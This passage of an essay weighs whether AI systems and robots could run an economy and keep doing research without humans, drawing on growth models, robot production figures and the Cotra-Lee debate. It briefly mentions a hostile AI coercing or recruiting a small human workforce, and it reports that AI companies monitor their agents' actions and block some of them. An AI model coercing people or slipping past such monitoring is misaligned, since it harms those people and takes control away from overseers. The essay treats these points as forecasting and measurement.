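Real economies have tasks of both kinds. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, but nothing replaces electricity in a data centre. Substitution also gets easier with time, as engineers redesign products to avoid whatever is scarce. So a defender of the remainder view has to identify tasks that only humans can do and that the economy cannot drop or design around. A defender of the zero view can argue either that machines can do those tasks or that the economy can do without them.

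If machines can do every task, the difficulty disappears whatever the value of ρ. Each xᵢ is then the sum of human and machine work, which stays above zero even when the human part is zero, so output no longer requires human labour. In these terms, adequacy is the moment when no human-only block remains. The formula does not capture supremacy, because extra work never reduces output in it. Supremacy comes from costs that the formula ignores, such as food and the trouble of dealing with people.

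The number of workers needed falls to zero only if all labour is automated. Suppose an industrial economy has 30 million workers, a figure chosen only for illustration, and its output stays constant. Automating 99 per cent of the labour would leave 300,000 workers, automating 99.9 per cent would leave 30,000, and automating 99.99 per cent would leave 3,000.

Even 3,000 workers would face some of the problems of small populations. They would fill only six of the 500-person niches in Stross's example, and with 25-year careers they would need 120 successors a year. If their tasks were essential, the machines would depend on that recruitment continuing.

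Past plans for "unmanned" factories have usually included a few people. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese study of the 1970s, "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing", whose proposed factory would have needed a crew of 10 where a conventional one employed about 750. The same reduction of nearly 99 per cent across an economy of 30 million workers would still leave 400,000.

### How fast an economy without workers could grow

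If no task needed humans any more, the economy could double in about a year with today's production methods, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper uses official American statistics on what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, along with figures for how much equipment and how many buildings each sector needs and how fast they wear out. It then removes the workers and finds the fastest rate at which all the sectors can grow together if they reinvest everything they make. Economists name this rate after von Neumann, who also worked on the problem.

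In symbols, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every sector. Ax is what the sectors use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment. K is the stock of capital needed per unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new capital required for growth at rate g. The solution gives both the highest possible g and the mix of sectors that can sustain it.

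Suppose an economy has a single sector, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 80 cents' worth of machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out every year. Replacing them takes 8 cents, which leaves 42 cents for expansion. Since 80 cents of new machines allow another dollar of yearly output, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.42/0.80, or about 0.53 a year, and double in about 16 months.

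The study gives several versions of the result, each adding a factor that slows growth. The figures below are for plants that run around the clock except for realistic maintenance pauses.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 |
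| Delays in construction and installation | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Replacing human workers with robots and computers makes little difference to the doubling time. The model assumes that each robot body costs $30,000 and that a computer needs one quadrillion operations a second to match a human brain. If the robots and computers both cost ten times more, an economy with plants working at their current intensity would still double in just over two years. But plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase doesn't test the worst case. Industries in other countries give results similar to those for the United States, with an average doubling time of about 1.3 years, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable.

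Energy matters more, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year, compared with 0.79 for one powered by fossil fuels. The current American economy also has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, and changing it would take several years.

All of this assumes full automation from the start. The study treats robots' present lack of dexterity and intelligence as a problem that advanced AI would readily solve, but doesn't try to show that such AI is coming. It argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. This seems right, but it applies equally to anyone who cites the doubling time as evidence for the zero view. The calculation shows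 that a fully automated economy could replace everything that wears out and have plenty left over, but not that every human task will be automated.

The statistics could also hide a problem with closure. They measure sectors in dollars, so a cheap material with no substitute appears only as a small part of some larger purchase. Quiggin's estimate of the population behind American imports has the same weakness. The model also assumes a closed economy, which has to make whatever America now imports.

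If automation is incomplete, growth increases the number of workers needed. Suppose 30,000 workers remain after 99.9 per cent automation, and output doubles every year while each unit still takes the same amount of human work. After ten years, output is about a thousand times higher, and the economy needs more than 30 million workers again. It would have to automate much of their work or stop growing for lack of people. Holders of the zero view can fairly say that this would give everyone involved a very strong reason to automate the remaining tasks, but it doesn't show that those tasks can be automated.

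### An economy with no need for food or medicine

An economy that can reproduce itself doesn't have to make everything that ours makes. In the model's fastest-growing version of the American economy, household consumption is zero, and construction, machinery, metals, metal products, motor vehicles and electronics together rise from about 10 per cent of output to about 62 per cent. Every sector remains in the model because each still buys what it buys now. Data centres, for example, still buy advertising even though households no longer buy anything.

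A real machine economy could drop much more. Cotra's definition requires chips, power, robots and the industries that supply them, but not wheat, antibiotics, schools, shoes or hospitals, because AI systems don't eat or fall ill and, by assumption, all humans are dead. Even if the AI industry needed no humans, producing everything that people now make for one another could still require millions of them.

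Shortening the list of products makes closure easier. In the NASA calculations, the lunar design with 18 elements needed about one sixty-sixth as much soil for full closure as the 84-element mix modelled on American industry. Designers of a machine economy could likewise leave out anything hard to make that the machines didn't need.

AIs still need chips, which are among the hardest things to make. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer who put microelectronics at the top of everyone's list of "vitamin parts", the parts a self-replicating system has to import, because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. The lunar factory could have imported them, but an AI population would have to make them itself, with all the optics, chemicals and precision machinery involved, unless it found quite different hardware to run on. Leaving out food and medicine removes a large part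 of the modern economy, but probably not the part that is hardest to make self-sufficient.

The narrower economy also matters while people are still alive. A country's chip factories could run without people while its hospitals still depended on nurses. Cotra's stages allow for this, because each sector can reach adequacy at a different time, but she expects progress in AI research and AI production to determine how quickly the others follow. She thinks that once AI reaches supremacy in AI production, humans would be worse than useless for any checkable physical goal in any sector.

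## The view that some humans will remain indispensable

Timothy B. Lee expects machines to depend on people for a long time. In his debate with Cotra, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in 2026, he gives a self-sufficient AI population less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. That leaves 30 or 40 per cent for dates more than fifty years away. So he mostly holds the milder form of the remainder view, since he thinks people will probably not stay indispensable forever.

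Lee bases the forecast largely on having written about robots that seemed ready and then spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although he doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to become reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were thin.

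His other example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. By Lee's account, its software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99 per cent, with a hundredth as many mistakes, proved very hard. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet and get regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

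Delivering lunches isn't very profitable, though, and chip factories might automate faster because more money is at stake. Lee doubts this, since a chip factory without people would save thousands of salaries but might not run much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies want additional factories more than faster ones, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips, isn't expanding quickly enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but isn't sure that a labor shortage is preventing them from being built.

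### Hands, repairs and working lives

Cotra points out that factories already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. She suspects that these robots are of little use mainly because their AI isn't good enough, and she thinks the same was true of driverless cars. If she is right, a large improvement in AI would make many existing robots useful at once.

Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brings up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that, as she understands it, nobody has the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands, so robots have no data from which to learn the same skill. She has also heard the reply that robots could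 use different senses, as driverless cars supplement their cameras with radar and lidar.

Some evidence suggests that good software can make up for poor robot hands. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, mention that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But a gripper that can do some delicate tasks may be useless for others, and software won't stop a motor from wearing out.

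Lee considers wear at least as serious a problem for robots as hands. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Cotra asks whether we should extrapolate the trend once robots are as good as human bodies and production doubles every year. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he thinks we could learn little about repairs from the trend. If an elbow motor stops working every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will want it at any likely price.

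A simple model shows how much depends on this. In Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, robots that build robots increase in number only if

P = (r/δ) × e^(Ka)

is greater than 1. Here r is the number of new robots that each working robot contributes in a year, δ is the rate at which robots retire, a is the size of the robot population, and K describes how a larger population changes each robot's productivity. If it makes no difference, K is zero and P is r/δ. Since 1/δ is the average working life in years, P is then just the number of robots that one robot adds before it retires.

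Suppose each robot does enough mining, smelting and assembly to add half a robot a year. The robots must then last more than two years on average, or their numbers will dwindle. If they lasted a week, each would have to add robots at a rate of more than 52 a year. Repairs can lengthen a robot's life, but they also lower r, because robots have less time to make new ones when they are repairing one another.

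The model also implies that a robot population can be large without being self-sufficient. The baseline scenario of Zaccone and colleagues starts from a bank's projection of a billion humanoids in 2050 and reaches about four billion by 2100. People still organise the factories in that scenario, so the four billion robots could die out if humans did, whereas a much smaller population with P above 1 could continue without people.

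Lee thinks the answer might be "never" because a living body may be a different kind of technology. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Robot hands made of steel and plastic might likewise never match human hands, which can heal. Cotra answers that AI might bypass such robots, because superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in a biology laboratory to develop the microscopic self-copying machines she speculates about. Lee concedes that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it could take decades. They disagree here about how fast a superintelligence could invent radically new technology, and sidewalk robots provide little evidence about that.

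### The last one per cent of the work

Even a good humanoid robot may not be worth buying. For most tasks, Lee says, a simpler, cheaper and more durable machine can already do 90 per cent of the work, as long as somebody brings it the parts. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person to do the rest, and then expand the operation. Robotics could therefore advance quickly while people remained essential, and he would take rapid progress with few humanoids as a sign of this.

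Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining work. She notes that programmers first automated mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, and that a single kind of training later produced systems that could write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. Physical work might follow the same pattern, with one kind of robot taking over thousands of odd jobs that nobody would have bothered to automate separately.

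Lee's argument is partly about prices. A company that pays a person to carry boxes because a robot would cost more doesn't strictly need a person. But if every human died tonight, a robot that somebody could have built but didn't would be no help. If an essential task hasn't been automated, output falls to zero without humans, whether the task was too hard to automate or people were just cheaper. So the argument is a good reason to expect self-sufficiency to come later than the technology would allow, but a weaker reason to think it can't be reached.

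The work left for humans is also spread across many places. Cotra suggests that an AI population might get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee rejects this because the work requires people in many places at once, such as at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole and in a crawl space where fibre-optic cable has to go.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50,000 such sites and each needs one person present at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so with days off, holidays and illness it takes about five workers to cover one post, and the 50,000 sites need 250,000 people. If the job at each site takes ten minutes a day, the work fills less than 1 per cent of the hours the sites pay for. About 1,700 people could do it if it were all in one place. Better machines might cut the ten minutes to one, but the number of workers would stay the same, because it falls only when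 a site no longer needs anyone.

But the sites may not need somebody at all hours. Suppose each site needs a visit only once a month and can wait for it, and the visit takes one worker a day, including travel. About 2,300 people working five days a week could then look after all 50,000 sites. Much of the economy could tolerate a day's delay, especially if the machines had spare parts and could switch to other equipment in the meantime. Lee's examples of the pole and the crawl space seem closer to this kind of work than to a post that must always be staffed.

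Engineers could also redesign the sites. Near the end of the debate, Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could probably do most tasks if people gave the world's machines "bigger knobs or something". Crude robots suit very small jobs particularly well, because they have time to be slow. A robot that takes two hours over a ten-minute task would be too slow for an assembly line, but fine at a remote pumping station where it has nothing else to do. Three robots at each of the 50,000 sites, including spares, would total 150,000.

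Lee uses similar reasoning to argue that the remainder must be large. If an AI civilization needed only a thousand human bodies, he says, it could replace them with robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing them. This seems right, but it also means that a small remainder probably wouldn't last. Once only a few thousand people were needed, replacing them with even very expensive robots would cost little compared with the whole economy. The exception would be a task that no robot could do at any price, and Lee doesn't claim to have found one.

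### Tacit knowledge and Fogbank

Lee also doubts that the machines would have enough knowledge. If everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the equipment and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

Nobody has tried this with chips, but the United States had a smaller version of the problem with Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear weapons. Production ended and the plant closed after a decision in the early 1990s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads, later needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material, according to *Nuclear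 Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. According to the report, the agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left.

The agency spent $69 million on production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. Besides lost knowledge, GAO blames an unrealistic construction schedule, disagreements about safety rules, and the agency's failure to test the process in a pilot plant as planned. The agency denied having forgotten the recipe. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admits only that the retirements complicated the work, and describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old. The agency had a reason to defend its reputation, but it had been making the material successfully since the spring of 2008.

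The missing detail was apparently an impurity. *Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, sums up a later article from the Los Alamos laboratory as "It's the impurity, stupid!" If so, more careful records might not have helped, because people rarely write down a contaminant they don't know is important.

One of Cotra's two answers to the problem of tacit knowledge is that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can start with the textbooks, do a new task badly and improve by trial and error. Fogbank gives this some support, since the agency recovered a process few people remembered, and the serious trouble seems to have lasted a year or two. But the people recovering it could call on the rest of the weapons complex and on commercial suppliers, and nothing else stopped while they worked. A chip industry with a thousand such problems at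 once would be in a much worse position, especially if it needed new chips to keep its own machines running.

Her other, more relevant answer is that companies will already have trained AI systems to do the work because it is profitable. In Lee's example, people run the factories until the moment they vanish. A self-sufficient AI population would by definition already have been running them, so the knowledge would not be lost when the people died. Human apprentices watch and practise to learn a great deal that nobody has written down, and machines might do the same if their senses and hands were good enough. Tacit knowledge would therefore delay the handover, perhaps by a long time, but it would keep people indispensable permanently only if machines couldn't learn it through practice.

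Machines would have one clear advantage, because a trained system doesn't retire and its owners can copy it. That would have prevented some, but probably not all, of the trouble with Fogbank. A machine that had made Fogbank for twenty years might have missed the impurity, as its human predecessors did, and would then still have needed trial and error when the supply of raw material changed.

### Robots and tradespeople in late 2026

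The Epoch AI study by Denain and Rivière bears directly on Lee's claim that robots will spread slowly. Denain and Rivière examine how fast factories could make robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They combine recent production trends, past cases in which demand suddenly jumped, and a count of the factories and components that robots require. They estimate production in 2025 as follows.

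| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month figure is less impressive than it looks. Doubling is easy when production is tiny, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity because the robots couldn't yet do much useful work.

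The historical cases include American fighter planes, whose annual production was growing by a factor of 1.25 before the Second World War effort and 2.8 during it. If demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, similar accelerations would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Counting factories and components gives lower figures. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them go to humanoids. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

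If production reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, making another 100 million robots would take about three years. That would be six years after the jump in demand, sooner than Lee's 10 to 20 years. If production stayed at 10 million, it would take ten years, and the early robots would have to last that long. If they lasted only five years, the population would never exceed 50 million. Better hands would also make the robots harder to produce. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

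The estimates leave out robots that help to build robots, which could speed up the roll-out considerably after the first few years. They also assume the leap in ability that Lee and Cotra disagree about. The study therefore makes Lee's projected roll-out look somewhat pessimistic, but not his forecast as a whole.

Shipments of humanoid robots have kept growing. Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). For the same six months, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (GDN Online, 2026) and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters (IT之家,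 *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, December 2026).

Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The number has begun to rise rapidly, but he meant robots that do useful work. In the first half of the year, more than 60 per cent of humanoids went to entertainment, performances, research and data collection. Counterpoint Research puts manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehousing at 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots together. Most of the third quarter's growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, and IT之家 describes the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Exceptions include a pharmacy project that has moved from a trial to daily operation. None of these counts shows how often the robots break down, the figure that matters most for Lee's argument.

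People are still building the data centres that AI runs on. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the United States will need between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030, depending on how much companies invest in AI. Each megawatt of AI data centre takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work, so a one-gigawatt site would keep 900 electricians busy for a year. All the trades together would need about 5,000 worker-years to build the site, plus another 6,000 for the power plants. Apprenticeships last four or five years, and newcomers often acquire tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise hazards, by watching older colleagues. These figures cover the labour needed to expand AI with today's methods, but not how many people it would take to keep existing data centres running, or how much of the electricians' work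 robots could do in ten years.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, but nobody has measured the number. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of production, find out what people and machines do at each step, and work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. She wants to track the number partly because a few thousand people would be much easier for a hostile AI to coerce or recruit than a million. A count would have to settle whom to include. A chip engineer needs food, a doctor and eventually a successor, so the AI industry could need many more people than work for it. Neither Cotra nor Lee says which of these groups the estimate covers.

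### Humans as the source of goals

People might be indispensable even if machines could do all the work, because without people the machines might have no reason to do it. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, predicts that when the last human dies, machines "will simply no longer be needed and will cease to operate". The paper is mostly about falling birth rates, which Dougan proposes as a Great Filter, a barrier that prevents intelligent species from spreading through the galaxy. A species that died out this way might leave machines behind. If they could carry on alone, he argues, we would expect to see machines from other worlds colonising the galaxy. We see none, and he thinks the most likely explanation is that machines never become conscious and remain tools.

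This assumes that only a conscious machine could keep going without its makers. A thermostat isn't conscious, but it keeps an empty house heated until the fuel runs out. Similarly, an AI population whose last instruction was to keep its power plants and chip factories running could continue with nobody to benefit, if it were able to do the work.

The absence of visible alien machines is also weak evidence about consciousness. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, concludes from this absence that probably no old civilization within reach of us ever built a self-extending industry in space. He thinks the machines of such an industry would have had good reason to spread, although they might have done so too quietly for us to notice. Either explanation fits what we observe, as does the possibility that we are alone.

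Ivliev treats motivation separately from capability. His definition of a self-extending space industry lists six abilities, including repair, the use of local materials and the manufacture of critical components. Motivation isn't among them, because he regards it as a property of whatever makes the decisions. He then lists goals that would justify spreading to other stars, such as surviving a disaster at home and preserving knowledge, and says that sending out backups is worthwhile if

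pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is how much the civilization values its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. That cost would be tiny for a civilization with such an industry, so even a small p would justify the backups. Technology can lower c, but it cannot make a civilization value its own survival and knowledge. If V is zero, the backups are not worthwhile, however likely a disaster is and however little they cost.

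Ivliev assumes that the civilization making the decision has values, and so doesn't need to ask where a machine would get them. People could have supplied those values in advance. Humans would then be necessary as the source of the civilization's goals, but they wouldn't have to survive for it to keep pursuing them, just as a book can still be read after its author dies.

A defender of the stronger claim could answer that no instruction covers everything. Eventually the machines would have to choose between keeping old data centres running and building new ones, or their orders would stop making sense, and there would be nobody to ask. People interpret instructions for one another all the time. But whether machines could do this without us depends on their abilities, so this version of the argument just adds interpreting instructions to the list of tasks that only humans might be able to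 do, and Dougan doesn't show that machines couldn't do it.

The distinction affects how to read Cotra's forecast, because her definition leaves out what an AI population would want. A population could meet the definition and still stop if none of its goals called for continuing. Wanting to continue also wouldn't be enough if the machines couldn't replace their worn-out bearings.

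## Whether scientific discovery can go on without human scientists

Machines that could replace every worn-out bearing would still rely on methods people had invented for the world as it was. For example, if the copper content of the best remaining ore fell by 2 per cent a year, the machines would have to dig up twice as much rock for each kilogram of copper after 35 years, and about 57 times as much after 200. They could manage with known methods for a long time by using more energy, and recycling would help, but eventually they would have to find a substitute for copper or a new way to extract it. They would also have to deal with hazards nobody had planned for, such as the heat and pollution that Cotra expects a growing AI industry to cause.

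Finding a substitute for copper is probably much easier than developing a new theory of physics, so machines might discover enough to survive without advancing science much further. The zero view includes the stronger claim that discovery in general would need no humans.

### Why a shrinking population could run out of ideas

Many economists treat ideas as something that people produce, so that more people means more ideas. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens in such models if the population shrinks instead of levelling off. One of his equations for new ideas is

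Ȧ/A = αN^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge and Ȧ is the amount people add to it each year, so the left side is the growth rate of knowledge. N is the number of people, any of whom may have an idea while working, and α is how productive they are. If people duplicate one another's efforts, λ is below 1. β is how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates.

In the simplest case, where λ is 1 and β is 0, a constant population makes knowledge grow at a constant rate forever. But if the population falls by a fraction η every year, only a finite amount of thinking remains. If today's population is N, the person-years lived from now on total N/η. With a 1 per cent annual decline, that is 100N, the same as a century at today's population. In the projections that Quiggin discusses, where the population halves every hundred years, the total is equivalent to about 144 years.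 A finite amount of thinking produces a finite amount of knowledge, so growth slows towards zero and living standards level off while the population shrinks. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

In this case, income per person levels off at e^(g/η) times its starting value, where g is its growth rate when the decline begins. When g and η are both 1 per cent, that is about 2.7 times. Income levels off lower if ideas get harder to find. Case studies that Jones cites put β at 2 or 3, depending on λ, and income then ends up only 60 to 90 per cent higher than at the start.

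Henrich's model of toolmaking has a population threshold below which skills are lost, but Jones's model has none. In Jones's model, a constant population of any size keeps producing ideas, though ever more slowly if β is above zero, and discovery stops only if the population keeps shrinking. The model also assumes that no knowledge is lost. Jones adds that living standards would eventually fall if knowledge decayed at a constant rate.

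In a version where families choose how many children to have, even an ideal planner who starts too late can end up with an Empty Planet, because by then extra people would add too little to the flow of new ideas. Jones doesn't offer this as a forecast, and he names artificial intelligence as one thing that could keep living standards growing while the population falls.

### Putting machines into the equation

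Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide research into tasks, some for people and some for machines. They combine the tasks with the formula for output given earlier, and take ρ to be below 0, so every task is essential. In the notation above, the equation becomes

Ȧ/A = R × A^(−β)

where R is the amount of research that the tasks produce together. What happens next depends on how far automation goes.

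If machines take over some tasks and automation then stops, adding machines helps less and less. R ends up proportional to the number of human researchers, and a shrinking population again leads to stagnation, though at a higher level of knowledge.

Automation could instead continue, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In the long run, knowledge grows at the rate

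(c + s)/β

where c is the rate at which automation makes each researcher more effective and s is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Suppose that β is 3, automation adds 4 per cent a year to each researcher's effectiveness, and the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year. Knowledge still grows by 1 per cent a year. Discovery could therefore outlast a very long decline in the number of scientists. A million researchers declining at that rate would take about 1,400 years to reach the last one. When that person died, however, the remaining human tasks would go undone and R would be zero, however few those tasks were. (The algebra would happily continue with a thousandth of a researcher.)

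Once machines can do every research task, R no longer depends on people. Aghion and colleagues prove that knowledge then becomes infinite on a finite date if β is less than 1. The infinity need not be taken literally, and the proof doesn't apply if β is well above 1, as the case studies suggest. In their example, machines with a β of 3 would keep making discoveries indefinitely, but more and more slowly. The slowdown doesn't affect how many humans are needed, because discovery continues without them. People still make all the goods in the example, though, so it doesn't describe an economy without people.

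Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate an American economy that automates both production and research over time. If automation continues along historical lines, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last human tasks. These figures are preliminary, and they rest partly on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms automated in the past, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists expect much less from AI than its developers do largely because they take seriously how much the remaining human tasks can hold back growth.

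Choosing what to do may be the last human task in research, if there is one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, remarks that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. The claim is about present machines, and evidence from 2026 bears directly on it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

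AI companies have the most advanced systems and the strongest reason to automate research, but most of what outsiders know about their progress comes from the companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

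By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every working day of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

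Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. This fits Jones's remark, but the planning figure measures only what researchers ask agents to do. Researchers who enjoy choosing experiments may never ask an agent to do it, so they may not find out whether it would choose better.

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development its AI model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says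 Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, but the rise was steep on either account. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages.

None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Research could continue in a world without humans only at level 5. Even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research, a human would still supervise every piece of it.

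However, the zero at level 5 may exaggerate how much Claude needs people. Anthropic also has safety reasons to keep a supervisor. It screens every action its agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. A person who is there to stop dangerous actions isn't necessarily contributing to the research. Neither company has tested what would happen if the people left.

Outsiders can't check much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the other evidence, mostly benchmarks, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. It is also uncertain how much AI speeds up the work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic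 employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure in its title and estimates, with low confidence, that AI has the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent test of open-ended research, and its result was clearer. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has shifted away from the data a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question without seeing the human paper, and an author of that paper then graded the agent's work as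 a conference reviewer would. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, web access and separate computing time for experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every problem with their equipment. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

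The agents showed poor judgement. They began with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

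Criticism didn't help the agents much. Each agent could send drafts to a second AI that acted as a referee. The referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such referees to train better AI researchers, if the referees can tell good work from bad. This experiment couldn't establish that, because both papers were bad. The failures also fit Cotra's view in January that AI agents were worse than humans at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly.

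Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. But the organisers gave the agents an extra day and a chance to rewrite their papers more clearly. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

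AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. In 2025, a conference workshop accepted a paper by a system from the company Sakana, and a language conference accepted one by a system from Intology for its main proceedings, though humans helped prepare that manuscript. But a company can easily produce and submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A detailed rejection by someone who spent months on the question is therefore better evidence about quality than an acceptance.

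The test may still require more than a machine civilization would need. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving results on a known measure, which agents already do well. The search for a copper substitute has fairly clear measures of success, such as conductivity and cost. An agent with poor judgement about what deserves publication might make progress on it, although someone would first have to notice that copper needed replacing.

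### Open problems in mathematics

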